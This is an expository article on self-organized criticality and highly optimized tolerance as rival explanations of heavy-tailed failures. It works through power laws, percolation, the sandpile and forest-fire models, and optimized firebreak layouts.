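# Highly optimized tolerance and self-organized criticality as explanations of fragility

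## Heavy-tailed losses and the lattice models used to explain them

Self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) are two theories of why some systems suffer many small failures and, rarely, an enormous one. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, introduced SOC in *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987). The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle introduced HOT about a decade later as a rival explanation. Researchers have applied one or both theories to forest fires, blackouts, earthquakes, traffic, the internet and living cells.

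Both theories try to explain why small causes sometimes have very large effects. Nearly all fires started by lightning burn a few trees and go out, but occasionally a bolt no stronger than the others starts one that burns most of the forest. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), describe the electric grid in the same terms. Its connections and protective relays let it withstand most disturbances, yet small and apparently harmless events can set off cascades that cost billions of dollars. Interconnection improves performance, but it is also part of the problem because it lets a local failure spread to the rest of the system.

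### Power laws and heavy tails

Researchers often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance of a loss of size $l$ or more falls as $l$ raised to a fixed negative power:

$$P(L \ge l) = \left(\frac{l}{l_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad l \ge l_{\min}$$

Here $l_{\min}$ is the smallest loss to which the law applies (few real data sets follow a power law down to their smallest values), and $\alpha$ is the cumulative exponent. When $\alpha$ is small, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls slowly as the loss grows, so large losses are relatively frequent.

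Many authors work with the density instead, which is roughly the chance of a loss close to $l$. For continuous data the density falls as $l^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so its exponent is larger by one. Authors use $\alpha$ for both exponents, and confusing them matters because an exponent of 1.8 implies a finite average loss if it is cumulative but not if it belongs to the density. Here $\alpha$ always means the cumulative exponent.

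A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) calls a quantity heavy-tailed if extremely large values are more likely than under an exponential distribution. The chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a constant factor with each added unit of loss under an exponential distribution, but with each doubling of the loss under a power law.

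A power law with $\alpha = 1.5$ and an exponential distribution can both have a smallest loss of 1 and a mean of 3, so comparing them shows how much this matters.

| Loss of at least | Chance, power law ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Chance, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 90 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in $3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in $10^{217}$ |

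Up to about twice the mean, losses are more common in the exponential system than in the power-law system. If each system produced one loss per second, the power-law system would produce a loss a hundred times the mean about every seventeen minutes, while the exponential system would almost certainly not have produced one since the Big Bang.

The large losses also carry much of the total. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2005), works out the share for wealth, and the same algebra holds for losses. If $\alpha > 1$, the largest fraction $F$ of losses accounts for a share

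$$W = F^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

of everything lost. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the worst 1% of losses make up 22% of the total, against 4% in the exponential case. With $\alpha = 1.1$ they make up about 66%.

At $\alpha \le 1$ the formula breaks down because the mean is infinite. Any finite list of losses still has a finite average, but that average does not settle as the list grows. Newman fits an exponent of about 0.80 to the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. The largest of $n$ losses typically grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$, so with $\alpha = 0.8$, a record ten times as long typically has a worst loss about eighteen times as large and an average nearly 80% higher.

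Real losses have a maximum (a fire cannot burn more than the forest), so the true mean is finite, but its value depends on that maximum. Estimating the average loss therefore requires knowing how large the worst possible loss is, and a long record of everyday losses is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

Not every heavy tail is a power law, and fitting a straight line to a plot is not enough to tell them apart. Newman left blackouts out of his examples of power laws because he thought the evidence was too weak. He classed the sizes of US forest fires as not following a pure power law, though he allowed that a power law with an exponential cutoff for the largest fires might fit. Blackouts and forest fires are two of the main cases for which SOC and HOT are competing explanations.

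### Trees on a grid

Both theories use nearly the same standard toy model, a forest on a square grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a square and has no effect if the square is empty. If it hits a tree, the tree burns and the fire spreads between trees on squares that share an edge until it has burned the whole connected group, called a cluster. The size of a fire is therefore the size of the cluster that the spark hit, so explaining fire sizes on this grid requires explaining where the trees are.

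The simplest arrangement is random. Each square has a tree with probability $p$, independently of the others. Mathematicians call this model site percolation, a "site" being a square. When $p$ is 0.3, most trees stand alone or in twos and threes, but when $p$ is 0.9, almost all of them belong to one cluster that reaches from one side of the grid to the other, called the spanning cluster.

The change between these two regimes is sharp. Newman tracks the average area of the cluster containing a randomly chosen square. At low densities this average doesn't depend on the size of the grid, but above a density of about 0.593, the model's critical point, it grows with the grid. More generally, a critical point is the parameter value at which a disturbance can just spread across the whole system.

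Ziff (2011) explains in *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* that researchers have to find the percolation threshold of the square lattice numerically, and they have been doing so since 1960. Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, lists estimates that run from 0.590 in 1964 to 0.59274605079210 in 2015. The extra decimals don't matter for forests, but the rule for how fire spreads does. If fire can jump to any of the eight nearest classes of neighbour, instead of only the four adjacent squares, the threshold falls to about 0.096, according to simulations in *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020). A fire that throws embers can therefore spread across a forest that is too sparse for fire to cross by moving only between adjacent trees.

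Five mathematicians have proved that the sharp change seen in square grids also occurs at a critical point in a broad class of networks, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions* (2026) reports.

Exactly at the critical point, cluster sizes follow a power law. Newman gives an argument that needs no heavy machinery. Away from the critical point, the average cluster area supplies a natural yardstick, and one can say whether a given cluster is large or small by comparison. At the critical point this average becomes infinite and the yardstick disappears. Now zoom out, so that each new square covers four old ones. The small clusters vanish, but the large ones keep roughly their shapes, and the picture as a whole has the same statistics as before. So if $q(s)$ is the probability that a random square belongs to a cluster of area $s$, changing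 the unit of area by a factor $b$ can only multiply the whole curve by a constant:

$$q(bs) = g(b)\,q(s)$$

The only functions with this property for every $b$ are power laws.

The exact two-dimensional values in *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* imply that the chance of a random spark burning at least $s$ trees falls as $s^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 5/91$, or about 0.055. A fire of at least 10,000 trees is therefore only about a third less likely than a fire of at least ten. On an infinite grid at the critical density, every cluster is finite, a result that *$\theta(p_c,{\mathbb Z}^d)=0?$* (2026) credits to Russo in 1981. The infinite average fire size therefore comes from finite clusters of all sizes rather than from a single infinite cluster.

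### Sparks, barriers and yield

Random planting wastes a great deal of land. To say how much, one needs a measure of success, and Carlson and Doyle use the yield: the average density of trees left standing after a spark. If $\rho$ is the density before the spark and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share of the grid that burns, then

$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

On a very large random grid below the critical point, a fire burns a negligible share of the grid, so the yield equals the density. Above the critical point, let $P_\infty$ be the probability that a given square belongs to the giant cluster. The spark hits that cluster with probability $P_\infty$ and then burns a share $P_\infty$ of the grid, so the yield is $\rho - P_\infty^2$. At a density of 0.9, nearly every tree is in the giant cluster, so the yield is about $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$. A forester who can choose only the density,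 not where the trees go, gets the highest yield, about 0.59, at the critical point.

Choosing where the trees go greatly reduces the empty land needed to stop a fire from crossing the grid. A barrier is anything that stops a failure from spreading, and on the grid it is an unbroken chain of empty squares. The chain may run diagonally because fire does not cross corners. Mertens describes the shortest barriers across an $n \times n$ grid as the paths of a chess king that crosses the board in $n-1$ moves. On a 100 by 100 grid, 100 empty squares (1% of the land) can therefore cut the forest in two, while random planting has to leave about 41% of the land empty to break up the spanning cluster.

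Random placement almost never produces these arrangements. There are about 4.4 billion ways to leave eight squares empty on an 8 by 8 board. By Mertens's formula for the king's paths, 11,814 of them, or roughly one in 375,000, block a fire from crossing between two given opposite sides. The fraction is even smaller on larger boards.

The best place for a barrier depends on the spark distribution, the probability that a disturbance starts at each place. This distribution makes a large difference in a planned forest but none in a random one, where all squares are statistically alike. In a 10-by-10 grid with every square planted except the fourth column, the empty column is a barrier that uses ten squares and separates a block of 30 trees from a block of 60.

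- If sparks fall evenly over all 100 squares, the average loss is $0.3 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 60 = 45$ trees out of 90, and the yield is 0.45.
- If 90% of sparks hit the small block and 10% hit the large one, the average loss is 33 trees and the yield is 0.57.
- If the percentages are the other way round, the average loss is 57 trees and the yield is 0.33.

Without the barrier, any spark burns all 100 trees and the yield is zero, so the barrier is worth leaving ten squares empty. But if one stray tree grows in the gap in the forest with the yield of 0.57, it joins the two blocks. Any spark then burns all 91 trees, and the yield is zero again.

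### The two explanations and what they have to explain

According to SOC, a system's own dynamics bring it to its critical point and keep it there without outside tuning. A catastrophe is then an ordinary disturbance that started where it could spread. In Bak and colleagues' model of linked pendulums, the same small kick can shift one pendulum or set off an avalanche, depending on where it lands.

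According to HOT, design or natural selection places a limited number of barriers to maximize yield under the expected pattern of sparks. The resulting density is often far above the critical point. Catastrophes start where sparks are rare and protection is therefore thin, or where a flaw has left a gap in a barrier.

*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) attributes the difference between the SOC and HOT forests to how trees come to occupy the grid. In the SOC forest, trees sprout at random in empty squares and fires clear them, whereas in the HOT forest a person or a process like evolution has selected the layout.

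Both mechanisms can produce power laws, so a power law in the data is not enough to identify which one is at work, or whether either is. Newman describes several other processes that produce power laws, including random growth and rich-get-richer processes, and reports the conventional view that different mechanisms apply to different cases. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of a HOT system.

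An explanation of fragility therefore has to show why large losses occur and what the system is sensitive to, as well as reproduce a curve. Calling a system "fragile" is incomplete without saying which property is fragile and to what disturbances. *On the complexity of engineered systems and its effect on protocol deployment* defines robustness as some property of a system staying the same under some set of disturbances, up to a limit. The 10 by 10 forest with most of its sparks on the small block is robust to the common spark, but fragile to the rare spark on the large block and to the stray tree.

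An explanation should also indicate what would make large losses rarer, and the two theories differ on this. In a HOT forest, it helps to inspect the barriers, learn more about the rare sparks, or accept a lower yield in exchange for a margin of safety. A forest at a critical point has no designed barriers to inspect, and changing where the sparks land does not change the distribution of fire sizes. Thinning the trees would help for a while, but if SOC is right, the same dynamics that brought the forest to the critical density would bring it back.

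## The case for self-organized criticality

Physicists knew before 1987 that matter at a critical point produces power laws, but to get it there in the laboratory they had to set the temperature or pressure exactly right. In a longer paper of 1988, Bak and colleagues pointed out that a critical point that needs tuning will occur in nature only by accident, so it cannot explain power laws that turn up in many unrelated places. They proposed that in many large systems the critical point is an attractor, a state that the system approaches from almost any starting condition. They first tried to explain flicker noise, a slow irregular fluctuation found in electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the light of quasars. They illustrated the idea with a model of a sandpile, and this model connected it to catastrophes.

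### The sandpile

The pile sits on a square grid, and each square holds some number of grains.

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen square.
2. If a square now holds four grains or more, it topples: it loses four grains, and each of the four adjacent squares gains one.
3. Grains that go over the edge of the grid leave the pile.
4. Continue until every square holds three grains or fewer, and only then drop the next grain.

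(Bak and colleagues read the number on a square as the local steepness of the pile, but the arithmetic is the same.)

On a 3 by 3 grid with three grains on every square, adding one more to the centre makes it topple, which brings its four neighbours to four grains each. Those topple too, overloading the corners and the centre. When the pile settles, there have been ten topplings and 12 of the 28 grains have fallen off the grid. The centre is now empty, each corner holds one grain and the other four squares hold three. The next grain does nothing if it lands on the centre or a corner, and causes a single toppling if it lands anywhere else.

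The full grid was stable only until it was disturbed. A one-dimensional pile does settle in this least stable arrangement, because an added grain runs down to the end and leaves the pile unchanged. In two dimensions, each toppling disturbs several neighbours, so the disturbance multiplies and the pile sheds grains. According to Bak and colleagues, the pile comes to rest at the critical point, when the squares on the verge of toppling no longer form a network that can carry a disturbance over unlimited distances. A nearly empty pile reaches the same state by accumulating grains, because its avalanches die out before they reach the edge. Bak and colleagues wrote that once the system reaches the critical point, it stays there.

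To test this, they tripped single squares on 50 by 50 grids and counted how many others each one set off. In two dimensions the exponent $\alpha$ was close to zero, so avalanches of 10 to 100 squares were about as common as avalanches of 100 to 1,000. In three dimensions it was about 0.35. The two-dimensional plot was straight over only two powers of ten, which is a narrow range for a claim about all scales.

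One can also argue for large avalanches without a simulation. Most grains land in the interior, only toppling moves them, and in a steady state one grain must leave for each grain added. Some avalanches must therefore carry grains to the edge, however large the grid. Bonachela and Muñoz (2009), in *Self-organization without conservation*, call this argument incomplete at best, because a pile could also shed its grains in regular avalanches that sweep the whole system. Many real sandpiles do this because moving sand has momentum. But after several partly failed attempts, experimenters measured power-law avalanches in real granular piles.

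### Forests that burn and regrow

Unlike a toppling square, which passes on everything it loses, a fire destroys the trees it spreads through, so the physicists Drossel and Schwabl gave their forest a steady supply of new trees. In each time step, an empty square grows a tree with probability $p$, and lightning ignites a tree with probability $f$. Burnt trees leave empty squares behind. If fires burn out quickly, only the ratio $\theta = p/f$ matters. Most simulations therefore use a shortcut. They choose $\theta$ squares at random and plant a tree on each empty one, then strike a random square, remove the cluster it belongs to, if any, and repeat.

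*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes the result as a contest between growth and lightning. In a sparse forest, the clusters are small and a strike removes few trees, so the density rises. In a dense forest, a single strike can remove a cluster that spans the grid, lowering the density.

Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1994), in *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model*, turned this balance into an equation. If $\rho$ is the density of trees, about $\theta(1-\rho)$ trees grow between two strikes, because planting succeeds only on empty squares. A strike hits a tree with probability $\rho$ and then burns $\bar{s}$ trees on average. In a steady state, growth equals loss, so

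$$\bar{s} = \theta\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The tree density changes very little with $\theta$, so the average fire size grows almost in proportion to $\theta$. In Pruessner and Jensen's simulations for *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, the average fire burned about 1,500 trees at $\theta = 1{,}000$ and about 3,000 at $\theta = 2{,}000$.

The model produces fires of all sizes only if its processes run at very different speeds:

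$$\text{time for a large fire to burn out} \;\ll\; \frac{1}{p} \;\ll\; \frac{1}{f}$$

If trees grew back while a large fire was still burning, they would feed it along its edges and it might never go out. If lightning were as frequent as growth, it would kill trees before they had neighbours, and no large cluster could form. The sandpile needs only one separation of time scales, between the avalanches and the dropping of grains. Clar and colleagues argue that this kind of requirement is not a form of tuning, because processes with widely different speeds are common in nature, while a parameter would take one exact value only by coincidence.

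In the forest-fire model, changing the lattice or making some trees immune to fire did not change the exponents. Simulations at the time put $\alpha$ at about 0.15 for fires on a two-dimensional grid. In more than six dimensions, $\alpha$ appeared to settle at 1/2, the exponent of the simplest critical cascade.

### Why a critical cascade has an exponent of one half

In that cascade, called a branching process, each failure causes two more with probability $b$ and none otherwise. Each failure therefore causes $2b$ more on average, a number called the branching ratio. If the ratio is below 1, the cascade always dies out quickly, and if it is above 1, the cascade may go on forever. The critical case is a ratio of exactly 1, which occurs when $b = 1/2$.

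One can find how large critical cascades become by examining the failures one at a time and keeping a count of those still to be examined. The count starts at 1. Each examination removes one failure from the count and adds either two or none, with equal probability, so the count rises or falls by one, like a gambler's money in a fair coin-tossing game. The cascade ends when the count reaches zero, and its size is the number of failures examined.

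Because the game is fair, the average count over all cascades stays at 1, however many tosses have gone by. After $n$ tosses most cascades have ended and contribute zero to that average. The counts of the survivors have typically wandered up to about $\sqrt{n}$. For the average still to be 1, the surviving share must be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The exact calculation adds only a constant:

$$P(\text{size} > n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

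So $\alpha = 1/2$. About one cascade in 13 exceeds 100 failures, one in 125 exceeds 10,000, and one in 1,250 exceeds a million.

A branching ratio slightly below 1 is hard to distinguish from 1. At 0.9, cascade sizes follow the same curve up to roughly 200 failures and then fall off exponentially. At 0.99, they follow it up to roughly 20,000. A record with no cascades larger than that cannot be used to distinguish a critical system from one that is close to critical.

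Bonachela and Muñoz show how the branching ratio can reach 1, using a simplified sandpile in which each site is either loaded or empty. A grain that reaches a loaded site makes it topple and send two grains onward, while a grain that reaches an empty site stays there. The branching ratio is therefore twice the share of loaded sites. If the boundary is ten steps away and 45% of the sites are loaded, an average of about 0.35 grains cross the boundary for each grain added, so the pile fills up. At 55%, about 2.6 cross, and the pile drains. The share of loaded sites settles at one half, where the branching ratio is exactly 1, and it fluctuates less in larger systems.

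### What self-organized criticality implies about fragility

If this account is right, the largest failures need no special cause. In the branching process, every cascade starts with a single failure and spreads with the same probabilities at each step, whether it ends after one failure or a million. An investigator looking for a trigger in proportion to the damage would not find one.

The details of the components should hardly matter either. Near an ordinary critical point, materials with different microscopic structures share the same exponents. Bak and colleagues hoped that something similar would hold for self-organized critical systems, so they accepted crude models. If they are right, replacing weak components with better ones of the same general kind would change the distribution of losses little.

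That leaves the driving forces. By the balance equation, doubling the lightning rate halves the average fire. It does not save many trees, though, since in a steady state everything that grows eventually burns, and the same loss simply arrives in smaller portions. Slowing the growth reduces both the average fire and the total burned. (Nothing in the theory makes the critical state good for the forest. Chen and Prokopenko remark that SOC may explain how a system becomes critical but not what it gains from being so.)

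The balance equation is weaker evidence for SOC than it looks, because it holds in any steady state where only fire removes trees, whether or not the forest is critical. Pruessner and Jensen call it trivial to prove that the average fire size grows without limit as $\theta$ does, and say that this alone does not establish criticality. Criticality also requires the whole distribution of fire sizes to keep the same form as $\theta$ increases.

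### The forest-fire model under larger simulations

It does not seem to. Simulations in the 1990s had suggested that the density of trees approaches a limit of about 0.408, with a remaining gap proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta}$. Grassberger's *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* (2002) reported runs on grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 squares, with $\theta$ as high as 256,000. The densities he measured show the problem.

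| $\theta$ | Density of trees | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.3876 | |
| 1,000 | 0.3976 | 0.0100 |
| 4,000 | 0.4027 | 0.0051 |
| 16,000 | 0.4054 | 0.0027 |
| 64,000 | 0.4079 | 0.0025 |
| 256,000 | 0.4107 | 0.0028 |

A gap proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta}$ halves whenever $\theta$ quadruples, so the rises in density should halve too. They do at first but then stop shrinking, and by the last row the density has passed its supposed limit. Grassberger conjectures that it will keep rising to 0.593, the critical density of a randomly planted forest. By his very crude estimate, that would take a $\theta$ of about $10^{40}$, which is too large for any computer to simulate.

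The fire sizes did not follow simple scaling either. Over the middle of the range he found $\alpha \approx 0.19$, but the largest fires formed a hump that grew with $\theta$, and a line along the tops of these humps gave about 0.11. A single power law with a cutoff would have given the same value both ways. He concluded that the scaling laws in earlier work were spurious or transient, even though his data agreed with the earlier data wherever the two overlapped.

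He explains that a large fire clears a patch, which then regrows at a fairly even density. Nothing happens when the patch passes the critical density, because a dense stand, unlike an overloaded square in the sandpile, is stable until lightning strikes it. The forest becomes a patchwork in which most areas are far below or far above the density needed to carry a fire. The feedback between growth and lightning therefore holds the average density nearly constant but does not make each place critical. Fires still vary enormously in size, partly because the patches also vary enormously in size.

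Pruessner and Jensen reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They tracked a dip in the curve of cluster sizes and the hump beyond it. The position of the dip grew roughly as $\theta^{0.95}$ and that of the hump as $\theta^{1.2}$, so the curve changes shape as it stretches. One could work out $\theta$ from the shape alone, which would be impossible in a scale-free system.

### Systems that lose what they carry

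Bonachela and Muñoz argue that this problem is general. The sandpile tunes itself to the critical point because toppling conserves grains. If each grain in the simplified pile instead has a 25% chance of vanishing as it moves, the share of loaded sites still settles at one half, but the critical share rises to two thirds. The branching ratio then settles at 0.75, below the critical value of 1.

Adding new material between avalanches, as tree growth does, can make up the loss, but only at the right rate. In a related model with 32,768 sites, loading 2 sites between triggers left the system below its critical point, loading 8 brought it close, and loading 22 pushed it above. The right number grew roughly as the cube root of the system's size. In an infinite system, letting the loading go to infinity takes care of this automatically, so the tuning is easy to overlook. In a finite system, someone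 has to choose the number. Bonachela and Muñoz call such behaviour self-organized quasi-criticality. Their objection seems to refute the claim that the forest-fire model needs no tuning, but not the weaker claim that it spends its time near a critical point.

The theory has recently become stronger for systems that do conserve what they carry. The original sandpile had a small flaw, because under slow driving its density settles at exactly 17/8, or 2.125 grains per square, but a pile without edges starts toppling forever at about 2.125288. Hoffman, Johnson and Meisel (2026), in *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality*, attribute the mismatch to the lasting influence of the pile's starting state. They study a model in which particles wander at random, fall asleep when alone and wake when another particle arrives. They prove that in one dimension the model's density climbs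 to the critical value and stays there, which is the first proof of its kind.

Their proof that large avalanches are common is short. They add $k$ particles at the centre, one after another, once the system has reached its steady state. No two particles can sleep on the same site, so at least one of the $k$ must end up at least $k/2$ from the centre. At least one of the $k$ avalanches therefore reached that far, and since all of them have the same distribution, each has a probability of at least $1/k$ of reaching that far. The tail is thus at least as heavy as that of a power law with $\alpha = 1$. The two- and three-dimensional cases, which matter more for physics, remain unproved.

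### Near the critical point instead of at it

Jensen, who had helped to show that the forest-fire model breaks the scaling laws, later defended it. *The Forest Fire Model Revisited* (Palmieri and Jensen, 2017) compares the model with measurements of rainfall and brain activity. In both, the system seems to wander around a critical region without settling on a point. Water vapour builds up over the ocean, sometimes overshoots the level at which rain sets in, and drops when it rains. *The Forest Fire Model* (Palmieri and Jensen, 2020) argues that the model's true limiting behaviour appears only in forests too large to be relevant to real systems. On this view, the approximate scaling at moderate sizes is what matters for real systems, and the paper calls the model's imperfect scaling an asset.

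The point about size is a good one because no real forest has a $\theta$ of $10^{40}$. The evidence for wandering is less convincing. In the 2017 simulations, the forest's density was more than one standard deviation from its average about 32% of the time, but that is true of any normal distribution. This distribution was very narrow, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001 around an average of about 0.398 at $\theta = 1{,}000$ on a grid 20,000 squares wide. The 2020 simulations show a broader spread because they increase $\theta$ in proportion to the area of the grid, so each round of planting covers a fixed fraction of the forest. Whether a real system behaves like this depends on how much more frequent its disturbances become as it grows, which the model does not determine.

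The defence also weakens Bak and colleagues' reason for expecting details not to matter, which was that systems exactly at a critical point share their exponents. Near the critical point, the apparent exponent and the size of the largest events depend on how big the system is and how hard it is driven. A modeller who wants to predict them has to put back some of the detail that SOC was meant to make unnecessary.

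## The case for highly optimized tolerance

In the forest-fire model, trees grow at random sites. Carlson and Doyle thought this made it a poor guide to highways, computer networks and organisms, in which designers or natural selection have arranged nearly every part. A truly random traffic system, they point out, would have no lanes, traffic laws or means of avoiding collisions, and would jam at a much lower density of cars than real highways carry. In their own version of the model, a planner decides where to put every tree.

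### Planting for yield

The forest has 32 by 32 squares. Sparks are far more common in one corner than elsewhere, and the chance that the next one lands in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$P(i,j) \propto 2^{-\left(\frac{1+i/32}{0.4}\right)^2} \times 2^{-\left(\frac{0.5+j/32}{0.2}\right)^2}$$

Each factor is a piece of the tail of a Gaussian, or normal, curve. A block of eight rows and four columns in the corner (3% of the land) receives more than 85% of the sparks, while the opposite quarter of the forest receives a few in a billion. Carlson and Doyle chose a Gaussian because its tail is so thin that, if the fire sizes follow a power law, the power law cannot have come from the distribution of the sparks.

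They start with an empty grid and add trees one at a time, always on the square where a tree most raises the expected yield. A tree that stands alone costs almost nothing, since it burns only if a spark hits it directly. A tree that connects two blocks can cost a great deal. Suppose that the blocks have $s_1$ and $s_2$ trees and attract shares $P_1$ and $P_2$ of the sparks, and that the new tree's own square attracts a share $p$. It follows from the definition of yield that planting there raises the average loss, in trees, by

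$$s_1P_2 + s_2P_1 + P_1 + P_2 + p\,(1+s_1+s_2)$$

The first two terms are usually the largest, because a spark in either block now burns the other as well. Suppose one block has 200 trees and receives 2% of the sparks, and the other has 20 trees and receives 10%. The connecting tree then adds one tree to the forest but more than 20 to the average loss, so the connecting square stays empty until there is nowhere better to plant. Lines of such squares form firebreaks without anyone planning them in advance.

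The finished forest consists of compact cells surrounded by firebreaks, and the cells are smaller where sparks are more common. The forest's yield is above 0.9, compared with about 0.59 for the best random planting on a large grid. Nothing special happens when the density passes the percolation threshold as trees are added. The yield peaks at a much higher density, then drops as further trees fill in the firebreaks.

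This takes little optimization. When the forest is 90% full, the next tree has only about a hundred possible positions, while there are roughly $10^{143}$ ways to arrange that many empty squares. Carlson and Doyle liken the procedure to evolution by natural selection, which also makes small improvements to what already exists and never compares all the alternatives. In their 2000 letter, they report that even small amounts of design are enough to produce HOT states.

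They also offer a different explanation of why some systems might sit at a critical point. A system that can adjust only its density could evolve to that point because its yield is highest there, then move away as soon as finer control becomes possible.

Fire sizes in the optimized forest have a power-law tail because the optimization allows large blocks only where sparks are rare. The tail also appears when sparks follow an exponential distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which is itself heavy-tailed. It persists at densities somewhat below the one that gives the peak yield, where the corner with the most sparks is a checkerboard of single trees. A random forest, by contrast, has a power-law tail only at the critical density.

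The exponent is less certain. A forest of 1,024 squares can show a power law over three powers of ten at most, and Carlson and Doyle's simulations gave an $\alpha$ of about 1. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) repeated the tree-by-tree planting on a 128 by 128 grid. They got a similar yield, 0.904, but an $\alpha$ of about 1.5, which matched their own calculation. They could not identify the source of the discrepancy but suggested that the earlier simulations had produced too few data points. Both sets of simulations produced a heavy tail.

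### The four features

Carlson and Doyle list four characteristic features of HOT systems:

1. high efficiency and performance, and robustness to the disturbances that the design allows for;
2. hypersensitivity to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody anticipated;
3. specialized, structured layouts that chance would almost never produce;
4. power laws in the sizes of failures.

They rank the last as the least important because the other three separate HOT from criticality. A random forest at its critical point has a modest yield and no particular structure, and small changes to the forest do not alter the distribution of its fires.

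Computer networks are one of their examples. A network withstands moderate swings in traffic or the loss of a router, but a bug in its software can do great damage. They also see a role for design in natural disasters, because people decide how much to build in a hurricane's path. Economic losses have risen as population and infrastructure have become concentrated in dangerous places.

If the power law is not decisive, the way to recognize a HOT system is to disturb it. Carlson and Doyle suggest looking for radical changes in behaviour after a small rearrangement, a change at the system's boundaries, or the replacement of a specialized part by a more random one. Water pipes show this sensitivity. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000 (the number rises with the speed of the flow and the width of the pipe). In rough, twisting pipes, turbulence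 sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but this advantage is sensitive to small details such as the roughness of the wall or a slight vibration.

Identifying a HOT system requires checking whether the whole distribution of losses has changed, because a single outcome can change greatly in a critical system too. In a critical forest, moving a spark by one square can make the difference between burning no trees and burning thousands. Checking the whole distribution is much harder with a power grid or an ecosystem than with a model.

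### What one misplaced tree can do

A forest simple enough to work out by hand shows how large these sensitivities can be. It keeps the 32 by 32 grid, but the chance of a spark varies only from column to column, following the steeper of the two Gaussian tails, and each firebreak must take up a whole column. Carlson and Doyle also studied forests with straight cuts, though theirs ran in both directions. The first column attracts 47% of the sparks, the second 26%, the third 14%, and later columns progressively less.

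The layout with the highest yield has two firebreaks, in columns 2 and 6. They divide the 960 trees into blocks of 32, 96 and 832.

| Trees burned by a spark | Chance, sparks as expected | Chance, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (spark lands in a firebreak) | 27% | 6% |
| 32 | 47% | 3% |
| 96 | 24% | 9% |
| 832 | 1.4% | 81% |

The average loss rises from 50 trees with the expected sparks to 686 with evenly spread sparks, and the yield falls from 0.89 to 0.27. Evenly spread sparks make a block's chance of burning proportional to its size, so the largest fire becomes the most common one. Carlson and Doyle report the same reversal in forests optimized for Gaussian sparks and then exposed to uniform ones, where the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size. The planner left the big block undivided because sparks were rare there, so the design depends on an accurate estimate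 of where sparks fall.

When sparks fall where expected, the harm done by a flaw in a barrier depends on which blocks the barrier separates. One extra tree in column 6 lets fire pass between the two larger blocks, so 26% of sparks burn 929 trees each, and the average loss rises from 50 trees to 256. An extra tree in column 2 joins the two smaller blocks instead, and the average loss rises only to about 105.

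Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly guard against flaws, and against hazards such as several sparks at once, by accepting a yield below the peak. In the simplified forest, adding one more empty column lowers the yield from 0.89 to 0.86, and the planner has to decide where to put that column.

- Next to the second firebreak, it makes that firebreak two squares wide. If every empty square has a 1% chance of containing a stray tree, the chance of a breach there falls from about 28% to 0.3%. But if the sparks turn out to be evenly spread, the yield is still only 0.29.
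- In the middle of the largest block, it raises the yield under evenly spread sparks from 0.27 to 0.59. A single stray tree can still breach the second firebreak, though the fire that gets through has less to burn.

So the same sacrifice buys different kinds of protection, and the planner still has to guess which surprise to prepare for.

### Large losses without any mistake

Even with perfect firebreaks and exactly the expected sparks, the optimized forest in the simplified model loses 832 of its 960 trees about once in every 70 sparks. Newman and colleagues object to maximizing yield because it allows such disasters. They compare it to a gambler who bets to maximize total return and is certain to be ruined eventually.

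Maximizing yield means counting a fire of 832 trees as 26 times as bad as a fire of 32. A planner who fears ruin would give the larger fire more weight than that, and would give up some yield to make the largest blocks smaller. Newman and colleagues conclude that HOT produces a power law only with an extra assumption, indifference to risk. This restricts the theory more for engineers, who have reasons to avoid ruin, than for natural selection, which might simply maximize yield, though Newman and colleagues add that selection over long periods might favour safer designs. The objection doesn't affect much of the rest of the theory, since a risk-averse planner also has to place barriers by guessing where sparks will fall.

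### When barriers become almost free

The theory's own proponents raise a more awkward problem. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle show that the lattice forest stops making sense as it grows. A firebreak across an $N$ by $N$ grid uses $N$ of the $N^2$ squares, or $1/N$ of the land. That is 3% on the 32 by 32 grid, so the planner has to ration firebreaks, but only 0.01% on a grid 10,000 squares wide, where rationing is hardly necessary.

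They consider a regular grid of firebreaks with a spacing of $N^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is any number between 0 and 1. As $N$ grows, two shares shrink together:

$$\text{land used for firebreaks} \approx 2N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{forest burned by one fire} \approx N^{-2(1-\gamma)}$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, there is a firebreak every hundred squares in each direction. The firebreaks take up 2% of the land, a fire burns at most one ten-thousandth of the forest, and the yield is about 0.98. As $N$ increases, the yield approaches 1 for any spark distribution.

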